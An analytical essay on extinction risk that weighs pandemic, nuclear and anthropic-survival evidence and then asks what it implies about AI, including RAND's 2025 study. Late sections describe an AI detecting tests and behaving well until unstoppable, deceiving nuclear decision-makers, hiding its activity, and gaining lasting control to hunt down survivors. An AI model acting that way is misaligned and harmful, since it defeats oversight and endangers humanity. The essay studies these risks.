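Humans are numerous and widespread, but more than half of known human pathogens can also infect other species. Maslov and Sneppen (2017), in *Severe population collapses and species extinctions in multi-host epidemic dynamics*, calculate that a single epidemic could wipe out a species in which the disease was highly lethal if a more abundant species also carried it. For humans, the worst natural case might therefore be a disease that was mild in rats or birds but nearly always fatal in people, because animals could keep infecting survivors after human transmission had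 stopped. The disease would still have to reach every inhabited region and overcome any inherited resistance.

### Can past epidemics tell us the odds?

Some researchers fit a curve to the death tolls of past epidemics and extend it to larger ones. They often use a power law, in which the chance that an epidemic kills more than a share x of humanity is proportional to x^(−α). If pandemics that kill at least 1 percent of people occur once a century, the curve predicts one that would kill everyone once every 10,000 years when α is 1, and once every million years when α is 2. Giant pandemics are too rare to show which value is right.

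In 2021 Marco Marani and colleagues fitted a similar curve to epidemics since 1600. According to Duke University's announcement of the study, they also calculated that a pandemic wiping out humanity was statistically likely within 12,000 years. That would be a risk of about 0.8 percent a century, which is hard to reconcile with the roughly 300,000 years our species has already survived.

Curves based on pandemics that killed a few percent of people are poor evidence about extinction, because they contain no information about remote islands or inherited resistance, which matter most when nearly everyone else is dead.

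But the historical record could also make the risk look too low. David Manheim argued in 2018 that the chance of very large natural pandemics is more uncertain than history suggests. Aircraft can now carry an infection to every continent within days, and crowded farms give animal viruses more chances to adapt and infect people. Marani's team estimated that extreme epidemics could become up to three times as likely in the coming decades.

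Travel and crowding mainly help a disease spread, and do much less to make it deadlier to each person it infects. Travel also exposes most populations to many of the same infections, so few people are now as vulnerable to common diseases as Indigenous Americans were in 1492. Medicine has also improved, and COVID-19 vaccines were available within a year. These changes have probably made a global pandemic more likely, but there is little reason to think they have made extinction nearly as likely.

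### Engineered agents and mirror bacteria

Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, whether or not they kill. Someone trying to kill as many people as possible might be able to combine dangerous traits that rarely occur together in nature. They could also release a pathogen in many places at once, leaving remote communities less time to isolate themselves. The pathogen would still evolve after its release, and some people would be more resistant than others, but those limits might take effect too late.

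ÓhÉigeartaigh describes two scenarios from a 2023 study. In one, pandemics disrupt food, water, power and policing. In the other, an infection with a long incubation period reaches most of humanity before anyone falls ill. Both lead to the collapse of civilisation, which people could survive.

Mirror bacteria could escape more of these limits than natural diseases can. Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed, and all known organisms use the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so they might not respond properly to a mirror bacterium. Predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it.

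Nobody has made mirror bacteria, and in 2024 a group of leading scientists called for a halt to research aimed at creating them. They warned that the bacteria could spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in humans, other animals and plants. In that case, the bacteria could persist without human hosts, so killing people would not slow their spread. Damage to crops could also threaten people who had avoided infection.

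In 2020 Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics and 1 in 30 from engineered ones, which is more than 300 times as high. Both figures, like his figure for nuclear war, include permanent collapse as well as extinction. In a 2017 study, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie called the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen "extremely low" but did not rule it out. The history of epidemics gives some support to Ord's low figure for natural disease, but it can't show whether 1 in 30 is reasonable for pathogens that nobody has made yet.

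## Is survival evidence if no one could have observed the alternative?

Humanity has survived natural disasters and disease for at least 200,000 years, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Some researchers doubt that survival is good evidence about the danger, because nobody would be here to notice if everyone had died. That doubt matters little here. Humanity's long survival rules out a high natural risk of extinction. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is modest evidence that such a war was unlikely in any given year, but it is no evidence about how many people a war would have killed.

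### Disasters that leave no witnesses

An observation selection effect is a bias that arises because people can only observe outcomes that leave observers alive. Similarly, a fishing net with six-inch holes catches only fish longer than six inches, so the catch doesn't show how many small fish live in the pond.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, apply this idea to natural disasters. Their simplest model has a huge volcanic eruption that happens with probability P during some period, and that humans survive with probability Q. If people are still alive at the end, the probability that they have an eruption in their past is

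PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, and imagine 2,000 planets like Earth. A thousand have no eruption. Of the thousand that do, people survive on 100. People are therefore left to study the past on 1,100 planets, and they find an eruption on only 100 of them, or 9 percent. The true probability, 50 percent, is 5.5 times as high.

The gap grows without limit as Q approaches zero. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we "should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They call the unobservable part of history the anthropic shadow. For example, geologists could never find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that hit Earth in the last million years, however common such asteroids were.

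The paper is mainly about natural hazards, such as asteroid impacts, giant eruptions and nearby exploding stars, whose frequency researchers estimate from traces on Earth. Astronomers can reduce the bias with evidence from elsewhere, by looking for dangerous asteroids directly or counting exploding stars in other galaxies.

The argument has also come up in a debate about particle accelerators. In 1983 the physicists Hut and Rees argued that accelerators were safe because cosmic rays had struck the Earth and Moon at much higher energies for 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues object that if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, looked for evidence that avoids this problem. If such disasters often sterilised whole regions of space, most observers would live on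 planets that formed early. Earth formed rather late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, which suggests that these disasters happen less than once in a billion years.

### Why survival still counts

The main objection is that the shadow argument leaves out how much less likely people are to survive a dangerous history than a safe one. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, agrees that survivors of a dangerous history will usually find fewer disasters in their past than the true risk would suggest, but argues that the two effects cancel out.

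Suppose people look back over 22 periods and find two eruptions, each of which they had a 10 percent chance of surviving. That is one eruption per 11 periods, which is what survivors would typically find if the true probability of an eruption in each period were one in two. Should they suspect that it was?

| Evidence | Which probability it favours | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| People survived all 22 periods | 1 in 11 | 79,000 to 1 |
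| The survivors found two eruptions | 1 in 2 | 15 to 1 |
| Both together | 1 in 11 | 5,000 to 1 |

The second row is the anthropic shadow, and the first row overwhelms it. The combined result is exactly what the survivors would get by ignoring the shadow and treating eruptions like coin flips. The probability of k eruptions in n periods, none of them fatal to everyone, is

(n choose k) × P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k

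Only the last factor involves survival, and it doesn't contain P, so it can't affect which value of P fits the record best. Ćirković and colleagues use the same formula when they extend their model to a series of disasters.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history. Her existence never depended on Earth's volcanoes, so she can clearly treat a long period without a fatal eruption as evidence that such eruptions are rare. A human who knows the same facts has no reason to reach a different conclusion.

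*Against Anthropic Shadow* uses a thought experiment to show why this question matters in practice. You pick one of two guns at random, knowing that one fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You point it at yourself, pull the trigger and survive. You must then play again, with either the same gun or the other one. People who keep their gun have about a 50 percent chance of surviving both rounds, while people who switch have about a 0.1 percent chance. If survival taught you nothing about which gun you had, the choice wouldn't matter. Jonas Moss, who had argued in the comments that survival is uninformative, later withdrew the argument.

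Our survival of the Cold War is evidence that it was safe. This is easy to miss because everyone who asks about the Cold War has survived it. *Anthropics made easy?* points out that the relevant question is how likely it is that the Cold War was safe, given that we survived. By Bayes' theorem, survival raises that probability because we were more likely to survive if the Cold War was safe.

### Rival rules for reasoning from existence

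The disagreement is partly about what people can learn from their own existence. One rule is to take your existence for granted, so that it doesn't count for or against any hypothesis. This rule produces the full anthropic shadow, but it also implies that you might as well switch guns.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in some group, called the reference class. This leads to the doomsday argument. Suppose there will be either 200 billion humans in total or 200 trillion, and you are among the first 200 billion. A random human is 1,000 times more likely to be that early if the total is 200 billion, so you should shift heavily towards expecting humanity to end early. Many people find this conclusion hard to believe.

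Under the self-indication assumption, your existence favours hypotheses with more observers, in proportion to their number. In the doomsday case, this gives the larger total a 1,000-fold advantage from the start, which exactly cancels the argument. But the assumption also favours any theory in which the universe is full of observers, even when there is strong experimental evidence against it.

These two assumptions often conflict, but neither produces a shadow in the simple case of a single planet where every history that fits the evidence has the same number of people. The shadow appears under self-sampling if there are many inhabited planets and the reference class includes only observers at the same stage of their planet's history. *Against Anthropic Shadow* notes that this reference class is arbitrary and hard to define for aliens. Bostrom himself had argued in an earlier book that such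 conclusions are scientifically respectable only if they don't depend much on the reference class, but the anthropic shadow depends on it heavily.

Philosophers have not settled which rule is right. Thomas prefers to start from ordinary reasoning about chances, which works for both coins and volcanoes, and to worry less about what someone should believe if they had no idea who they were.

### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

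If the yearly risk of extinction is a constant μ, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this formula to rule out risks so high that humanity would have been very unlikely to survive this long. A species has a 10 percent chance of lasting 200,000 years if its yearly risk is 1 in 87,000, and about a one in a million chance if the risk is 1 in 14,000.

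| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly risk probably below | Yearly risk almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early modern humans in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Early modern humans in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The first members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The limits cover all natural causes together, including unknown ones. The last row gives the strictest limit, but it is valid only if earlier human species faced about the same risk as ours. "Probably" is also loose here, since someone with strong independent reasons to expect a high risk could still believe the risk is high after seeing the record.

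Even the weakest limit counts against the estimate by Marani's team that a pandemic would probably wipe out humanity within 12,000 years. If the risk had always been 1 in 12,000 a year, our species would have had about a 1 in 17 million chance of lasting this long.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much the selection effect could distort their result. A species needs time to develop language, writing and science before it can study its past, so perhaps every scientist is bound to find a long record of survival. They modelled this delay in four ways: as a single lucky step, as a step that becomes more likely over time, as a series of steps, and as a fixed waiting period.

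If developing science requires a single lucky step, the limits change little, however rare that step is. At most, 1 in 87,000 becomes about 1 in 53,000, and 1 in 14,000 becomes 1 in 12,000. This is because, if extinction were common, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so unusually early. For example, if on average species last 1,000 years and science takes a million to develop, the species that succeed will typically do so after about 1,000 years, and their scientists will find a short record of survival.

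The result changes only if science almost never develops early. If science always takes exactly 200,000 years to develop, every species with scientists has a record at least that long, so in this model the record is no evidence about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed timetable implausible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but they became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. If some groups could be more than 100,000 years ahead of others, the whole species could probably have developed faster.

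Thomas thinks even the rigid timetable would not weaken the limits. If science takes 200,000 years to develop, the existence of scientists shows that the species survived that long, which is evidence of a low risk. The two papers disagree about whether the record needs correcting, but both support the original limits.

Other evidence also fits the 1 in 87,000 limit, and much of it is less exposed to selection effects, because the survival of other species has little to do with whether humans became scientists. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Fossils suggest a mammal extinction rate of at most about 1.8 per million species-years, and there have been only 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across hit Earth about once every 6 million years. One estimate puts very large volcanic eruptions at one every 17,000 years, which would exceed the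 limit if every eruption killed everyone. But humans survived Toba, one of the largest, apparently without much trouble in at least some places.

### Are modern people more fragile?

These limits apply only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, objects that people now live too differently for ancient survival to be a good guide. For example, a solar storm in 1859 disrupted telegraphs, but earlier storms of that size did almost no harm because there was no electrical equipment to damage. We therefore can't infer how a modern power grid would cope from the fact that humans survived such storms for 200,000 years.

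Natural events can also set off human-made disasters. Baum counts seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which an object from space exploded or hit the ground and prompted a military reaction. In a crisis, officials might mistake such an explosion for a nuclear attack. The risk from disease may have changed most, because a pathogen that once killed a single isolated band, leaving no trace for archaeologists, could now spread around the world by plane.

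Baum's objection is right about collapse, because civilisation is only about 10,000 years old and most of the human record predates it. The objection is weaker for extinction. Baum's example of a more vulnerable population is a future one with no subsistence farmers, but hundreds of millions of people still live on small farms. There are also far more people, in far more places, than there were 200,000 years ago, which should have made extinction from most natural hazards less likely.

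Pandemics are the main exception, but the old limits still help show how much the risk would have to have changed. For natural disease to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, modern conditions would need to have raised the risk at least 14-fold, or 870-fold under the strictest limit.

Nuclear weapons are too new for any of these limits to apply. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of war between 1 in 3 and 1 in 2. If a nuclear war had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, Kennedy's estimate implies a risk of extinction that year of at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the highest natural risk consistent with the record.

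### Eighty years without a nuclear war

The record since 1945 is short, but we can calculate how strongly it supports a low risk of nuclear war. If the yearly chance of nuclear war is p, the probability of 80 years without one is (1 − p)^80. That is 0.85 if p is 0.2 percent and 0.20 if p is 2 percent, so the record favours the lower risk by a factor of about 4.3. Someone who began by thinking these two risks equally likely should now be 81 percent confident in the lower one.

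That is real but not overwhelming evidence, and it can't show that the risk was tiny. The same 80 years favour a yearly chance of 0.02 percent over 0.2 percent by a factor of only about 1.2.

Now suppose that the strongest version of the anthropic shadow is correct and people should take the existence of observers for granted. Let q be the chance that a nuclear war kills everyone. In any year, there is a chance pq that nobody is left. The probability of 80 peaceful years, given that there are still observers, is

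((1 − p) / (1 − pq))^80

| Chance that a war kills everyone (q) | Probability of peace if p is 0.2% | Probability of peace if p is 2% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 4.3 |
| 0.001 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 4.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 2.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If every nuclear war killed everyone, observers would always find a peaceful past, so on this view they could learn nothing from it about how likely war was. The less lethal nuclear war is, the stronger the evidence from a peaceful past. If the chance that a nuclear war kills everyone is below 1 in 100, as the evidence on food and refuges suggests, the ratio stays above 4.2. Thomas's reasoning gives 4.3 in every row, so the philosophical dispute hardly affects the answer for nuclear war.

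We cannot infer from the record how lethal a nuclear war would have been, because none took place. Before any adjustment for the fact that only survivors can observe the record, the probability of 80 years without nuclear war is the same however lethal a war would have been. Past pandemics do provide evidence of their lethality, because people caught the diseases and survivors could count the dead.

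Even a war that didn't kill everyone might distort the record. The essay *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* suggests that peaceful histories are overrepresented among observers because they contain more people. Suppose a war at any point since 1945 would have left the world with a quarter of its present population. If you were a random pick from everyone alive today in all the possible histories, the ratio would fall from 4.3 to about 1.9. This correction is much larger than the one for extinction, but like the original shadow argument, it ignores that more people would be alive today if the risk of war had been low. The self-indication assumption accounts for this and restores the ratio to 4.3.

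Selection effects do little to explain why so many nuclear crises ended safely if nearly all nuclear wars would leave survivors. The post *nuclear war anthropics* quotes a 2021 podcast in which the host, Julia Galef, said she would have given many of the near misses about a 25 percent chance of leading to war. Ten independent crises that dangerous would all end peacefully only 5.6 percent of the time. If one nuclear war in 100 killed everyone, counting only the histories with survivors would raise this to 5.8 percent, because nearly all the histories with a war would still be counted.

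Toby Ord, the guest, replied that such high totals suggest the individual estimates are wrong. The world may also have been lucky, but most of the near misses were probably less likely to lead to war than they seem in hindsight.

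## What does surviving these hazards show about surviving AI?

Neither nuclear war nor past pandemics seem to have been capable of killing everyone, so human survival so far is almost no evidence that people would survive a danger that could. The absence of a large nuclear war since 1945 is better evidence because people had to avoid one, though they did so partly by luck. In 2025, RAND published the most detailed study of whether AI could kill everyone and concluded that it would be very hard but not impossible.

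### The case for optimism

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates made the best-known version of the argument in July 2023. *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons* (Pringle, 2023) quotes his claim that international rules against the spread of nuclear weapons had prevented the all-out war his generation feared. In *The risks of AI are real but manageable*, Gates concludes that the best reason to believe people can manage AI is "that we have done it before".

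Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, points out that the world survived Stalin and Mao, whom he calls half-mad despots with nuclear weapons, and the brinkmanship of the Cold War, then cut its nuclear arsenals by 85 percent. He compares the fear that AI will annihilate humanity to the panic over the Y2K bug, a programming shortcut that many experts expected to cripple the world's computers on 1 January 2000. 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026) is more cautious, but finds a real case that people can handle AI as they have so far handled nuclear weapons on high alert.

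A separate argument is that people would be hard to wipe out even if they lost control of AI. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes a participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament who called killing nearly all humans "incredibly difficult".

Together these points make a respectable case. People have lived for 80 years with weapons that could kill hundreds of millions, under some terrible leaders, and the superpowers have not fought a nuclear war. Even if luck or judgement had failed and they had fought one, humanity would probably have survived.

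Gates's own claim was narrower. Time notes that he discussed only risks that already existed or soon would, not powerful AI systems that develop their own goals. Earlier that year, he had signed the statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Gates has also become much less optimistic. In an August 2026 essay, he argued that earlier technological revolutions are a poor guide to AI because they took generations and created new work for human minds. Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) quotes him as seeing "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" on the present course.

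### Staying alive and avoiding war

The optimistic argument combines two facts that need different explanations: humanity is alive, and no large nuclear war has happened.

Suppose leaders had managed nuclear weapons so badly that a full-scale war was certain. If that war had a 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone, which is about the highest figure the evidence supports, humanity would still have had a 99 percent chance of surviving to today. Perfect management would have raised that chance to 100 percent. Humanity's survival is therefore weak evidence that leaders managed the weapons well, favouring perfect management over hopeless management by only 100 to 99.

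Pandemics show even more clearly that survival can have little to do with anyone's skill at managing risk. Nobody in 1348 knew what caused plague or how to treat it, yet at least 40 percent of Europeans survived, even by the highest estimates of the death toll.

Eighty years without a nuclear war is modest evidence that the yearly risk of one was low, no matter how many people it would have killed. This is evidence about how often people let a disaster start, but someone worried about AI also wants to know what happens if one does.

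A nuclear holocaust could be more likely than an AI catastrophe even if AI is the greater extinction risk. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, calls doom from AI "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear holocaust this century is 10 percent, that one such holocaust in 1,000 would kill everyone, and that the chance of AI killing everyone is 1 percent. The risk of extinction from a nuclear holocaust would then be 0.01 percent, a hundredth of the risk from AI.

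### Luck, deterrence or good management?

Gates credits the rules against nuclear proliferation for peace, but they can't be the whole explanation. The main treaty took effect in 1970. By then the United States and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads between them and had already survived the Cuban Missile Crisis. The treaty limited how many other countries could start a nuclear war, but it did little to stop those two from fighting one.

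Deterrence probably did more to prevent nuclear war. Each side expected the other to destroy it in return, so neither had much to gain by attacking. This weakens the comparison with AI, because a company or country that develops AI recklessly faces no such certain punishment.

Luck mattered too. Nautilus describes how, during the Cuban missile crisis, the US Navy dropped depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. Two of the submarine's three senior officers thought they were under full attack and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at an American aircraft carrier. The third, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. Dean Acheson, a former US secretary of state, attributed the peaceful end of the crisis to "plain dumb luck".

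Hatfield, a US Navy lieutenant, contrasts two defence secretaries' views of the Cold War. Robert McNamara said that both sides "lucked out" in Cuba, while Donald Rumsfeld credited the resolve of free nations. Hatfield concludes that luck helped shape the outcome in Cuba, but skill and luck are hard to separate even in a single incident. Requiring more than one officer's consent before firing was good practice, but it was luck that Arkhipov was one of those officers.

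*The unbearable lightness of luck*, a review of research on nuclear crises, warns that overconfidence in people's ability to control nuclear weapons is itself a danger. In *Surviving the Unmanageable*, Wheeler and Williams argue that the assumptions behind Cold War crisis management no longer hold, partly because there are now more nuclear powers and new technologies. If they are right, the old methods may not work in the next nuclear crisis, let alone for AI.

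### Can people learn without a second chance?

Some pessimists reply that managing smaller hazards teaches us little, because people could recover from mistakes with those hazards. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong found this dispute by using language models to extract guests' arguments from a popular technology podcast. They compared LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligent AI in the long run. Both men consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how quickly it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

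Yampolskiy argues that people can recover from mistakes in cybersecurity but get no second chance with existential risks. LeCun expects developers to improve AI gradually and to find countermeasures as problems appear, as happened with other technologies.

People can learn to avoid the worst outcome without suffering it, though Yampolskiy is right that nobody can learn from extinction. No country could practise surviving a full-scale nuclear war, but the Cuban missile crisis frightened American and Soviet leaders enough that they set up a direct communications link in 1963. They also signed a treaty that year banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Airlines similarly learn from near collisions.

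AI developers hope to do the same. Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who planned to release less powerful systems first to minimise "one shot to get it right" situations. Bailey thinks this is the normal way to learn about a new technology, and that meeting a demand for certainty in advance would require superhuman foresight.

That approach works if early failures resemble the later, more dangerous ones. When a weak system misbehaves, its developers have a chance to notice and fix the fault. A much stronger system might detect that it was being tested, behave well, and misbehave only once nobody could stop it. Success with the weak systems would then create false confidence. Nuclear history can't show which case is more likely, because warheads don't behave differently when someone inspects them.

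### Does restraint carry over?

Optimists have a good answer to the objection that nuclear war could not have killed everyone, because many leaders believed it could. President Kennedy told the United Nations in 1961 that mankind must put an end to war or war would put an end to mankind. Even if they were wrong, how these leaders behaved is evidence of what people do when they believe humanity's survival is at stake.

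But an earlier generation held a similar belief and still went to war. Ben Landau-Taylor's essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026) describes how widely people feared after the First World War that another war would destroy civilisation. Governments founded the League of Nations and agreed to limit their warships. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. The Second World War began seven years later. Fear of total ruin has therefore worked once and failed once, which is too short a record to rely on.

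The Cold War success was also limited, because leaders refrained from using nuclear weapons but still built tens of thousands of them. A stored warhead is harmless until someone fires it or has an accident with it, whereas a sufficiently capable AI system might be dangerous as soon as developers start to run it. The closer precedent for AI may therefore be the arms race, in which restraint failed for four decades.

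The incentives are also worse with AI, because companies and countries can gain a great deal from making it more capable, whereas almost nobody stood to gain from a nuclear war. Gizmodo's *Bill Gates Warns Humanity About AI* quotes Gates as saying that he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI down worldwide. He doesn't expect one, because he thinks the geopolitical and economic incentives against slowing down are too strong.

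Existing institutions might still be useful models for governing AI. Gates wants an international body that borrows from nuclear inspections and aviation rules. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. But it also finds that researchers often use the comparison for purposes that don't depend on the two being alike.

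A treaty alone does not guarantee compliance. The Soviet Union joined the ban on biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. That treaty had no inspectors, whereas nuclear inspectors can count fuel rods and measure uranium. A similar system for AI would need something that inspectors could check as reliably.

If we count well-managed dangers as evidence about AI, we must also count failures such as COVID-19. Bill Gates warned in 2015 that the world was not ready for a pandemic. The World Health Organization estimates that COVID-19 caused about 15 million extra deaths in 2020 and 2021. Governments might have done better against a disease they thought could cause human extinction, and scientists did produce vaccines within a year. Still, most countries did not prepare, although experts had described the danger clearly and preparing would have been cheap compared with the pandemic.

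People banned atmospheric nuclear tests after measuring the fallout, and they phased out ozone-destroying chemicals after finding a hole in the ozone layer. They seem to be better at controlling a danger once it has done visible damage than at acting on a warning. That is reassuring about AI only if AI does visible damage before it does something irreversible.

### Do failed prophecies discredit warnings about AI?

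A different argument for optimism is that people have predicted doom before and been wrong. Bailey's examples include the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who in 1963 put the odds at "about three to one against survival" to the end of the century, and the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted in 1968 that famine would kill hundreds of millions of people in the 1970s. Bailey concludes that people should treat fears about AI with some skepticism.

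Some of these forecasts failed, but others were conditional, and nobody has tested them because the condition never came about.

| Forecast | Condition | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Baldwin, 1932: European civilisation will be wiped out | Another great war | The war came, and civilisation survived |
| Russell, 1963: humanity will probably not survive the century | None | Humanity survived |
| Ehrlich, 1968: famine will kill hundreds of millions in the 1970s | None | Far fewer people died |
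| Ehrlich and other biologists, 1983: human extinction is possible | A large nuclear war | No such war |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher: AI will kill everyone by default | AI far more intelligent than people | Not yet tested |

Baldwin's failed forecast counts most against the doomsayers, because the war it was conditional on did happen. Landau-Taylor estimates that the Second World War killed around 7 percent of Europeans, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War of the seventeenth century.

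Humanity's survival counts only modestly against Russell's forecast. He gave humanity a one in four chance of surviving, so someone who had been certain of survival assigned only four times as much probability to what happened. His forecast also combined a guess about how likely a nuclear war was with a guess about how likely it was to kill everyone, and survival doesn't show which was wrong. The best reasons to think he exaggerated the second come from research on fallout, food and climate, which is independent of his forecast.

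A list of past extinction forecasts can't include one that came true, because nobody would be left to write the list. We would therefore see a perfect record of failure whether such forecasts were usually foolish or usually sensible. Forecasts of smaller disasters don't have this problem, and some were right. Landau-Taylor credits the interwar pessimists with foreseeing the bombing of cities, though they overestimated what it would achieve.

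He also concedes that the failure of activists' vivid predictions may have little logical bearing on the more careful case for doom. His main complaint is that people skip important steps between claiming that a catastrophe is possible and claiming that it is coming soon. It is fair to expect those steps. People who warned of nuclear extinction never explained how the last survivors would die, and those who warn about AI should have to meet the standard that they failed.

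False alarms can also do harm. Scientific American's *Are We Too Afraid of Nuclear Weapons?* discusses the views of the political scientist John Mueller, who has argued that exaggerated fear of nuclear weapons had disastrous consequences. The article's own examples are the arms race and the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The people warning about AI are not all the same people who warned about earlier dangers. The If Anyone Builds It piece *Are you just pessimistic?* describes Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares as probably less worried than most people about nuclear war and worst-case climate change. It is odd to hold other people's nuclear forecasts against them, though that doesn't make them right about AI.

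### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

RAND's study, published in May 2025, covers the missing steps. Michael Vermeer led it, working with an engineer and a mathematician. He explains in Scientific American that they started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They thought humans were too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed for AI to wipe out with any tools it might have. The team examined only whether AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and ignored disasters that would leave a viable population.

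The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's findings on its three scenarios:

| Scenario | What AI would have to do | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Take part in launch decisions, deceive the people who make them, or seize control of the weapons | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Engineered disease | Obtain, design, make and release pathogens, then kill isolated survivors | Extinction not ruled out |
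| Heating the planet | Organise the secret mass production of extremely powerful greenhouse gases | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear |

The team's reasons for dismissing nuclear war fit the other evidence. Even if AI exploded every warhead over the places with the most fuel, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

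The team found disease harder to dismiss. Even if AI used pathogens that were nearly always lethal, which the team thought possible, it would still have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves, while the people who maintained its power supply and computers were dying.

The third scenario is the strongest challenge to the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tons of these gases, less than the weight of plastic the world makes each year, would make the whole planet uninhabitable. Being numerous and dispersed would not protect people, because the gases would spread everywhere and outlast any stored food.

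It would be very difficult to hide, though. Making 300 million tons over ten years would mean making 30 million tons a year. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported a rise of only about 13,000 tons a year in emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas. A secret programme could store its gas until the end, but scientists would probably detect even small leaks from production on that scale.

The RAND report calls the heating scenario "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", so people who cite the report as proof that humanity is too resilient to wipe out are claiming more than the team found. The team did conclude that extinction was implausible in all three scenarios unless someone was deliberately trying to cause it, and that even then it would be extremely hard to achieve.

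According to Vermeer, AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people

He thinks someone could plausibly build AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes halting AI development, because people value its likely benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases, improve the monitoring of new diseases and invest in AI safety research.

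The report also considers combinations of hazards. A pathogen would not need to kill more than 99 percent of people to cause extinction if nuclear weapons then hit the places where survivors had gathered. Nuclear weapons used this way are much more dangerous than in a war between states, because states would have no reason to target farming towns in New Zealand.

### An opponent that looks for survivors

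The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, replied that the study had asked the wrong question. People who seize power rarely kill everyone they want to rule. In 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 percent of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. The group argued that AI could similarly take control by showing enough strength, and could then cause extinction by any method, over any length of time. It also saw no reason for advanced AI to use only the three methods RAND chose.

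The Dutch example understates how much force it took to make the country surrender. More than 2,000 Dutch soldiers had already died in five days of fighting, and Germany had an army in the country. People also surrender because they expect to live, so they might fight much longer against an opponent they thought would kill them all.

But the point about time is strong. Soot falls out of the sky, fallout decays and an epidemic runs out of people to infect, so survivors on a remote island need only wait. A hostile AI that was still there after the first disaster could search for them, ruin their crops or stop them from rebuilding. Refuges that would probably save the species in a nuclear war would then be much less useful. However, the argument depends on AI first gaining lasting control, and the Observatory's reply does not show how likely that is.

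Sienicki and Sienicki describe the steps in a complete argument that AI could cause human extinction. An AI system, or people using one, must do something harmful in the real world. The harm must spread, attempts to stop it must fail, and the result must be a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Attempts to survive or recover must then fail too. They insist that each step needs its own evidence, so proof that AI can cause serious harm is not proof that it can cause extinction.

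Eighty years without a large nuclear war are evidence that people can sometimes stop a disaster before it spreads. The research on food and refuges applies to the last step in this sequence, but only for a hazard that fades by itself.

Sienicki and Sienicki also disagree with RAND about motive. They argue that AI could cause a catastrophe without hostility, for example because its developers specified its goal badly or because people misused it. RAND's first requirement is still reasonable for its own scenarios, since making 300 million tons of a greenhouse gas would take deliberate effort. But a system could set out to kill people as a means to some other goal, without seeking extinction for its own sake.

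People could permanently lose control of their future without any disaster, by handing over too many decisions to AI. They could remain alive and even prosperous, so the difficulty of killing everyone would not protect against this outcome.

### Which of RAND's assumptions are out of date?
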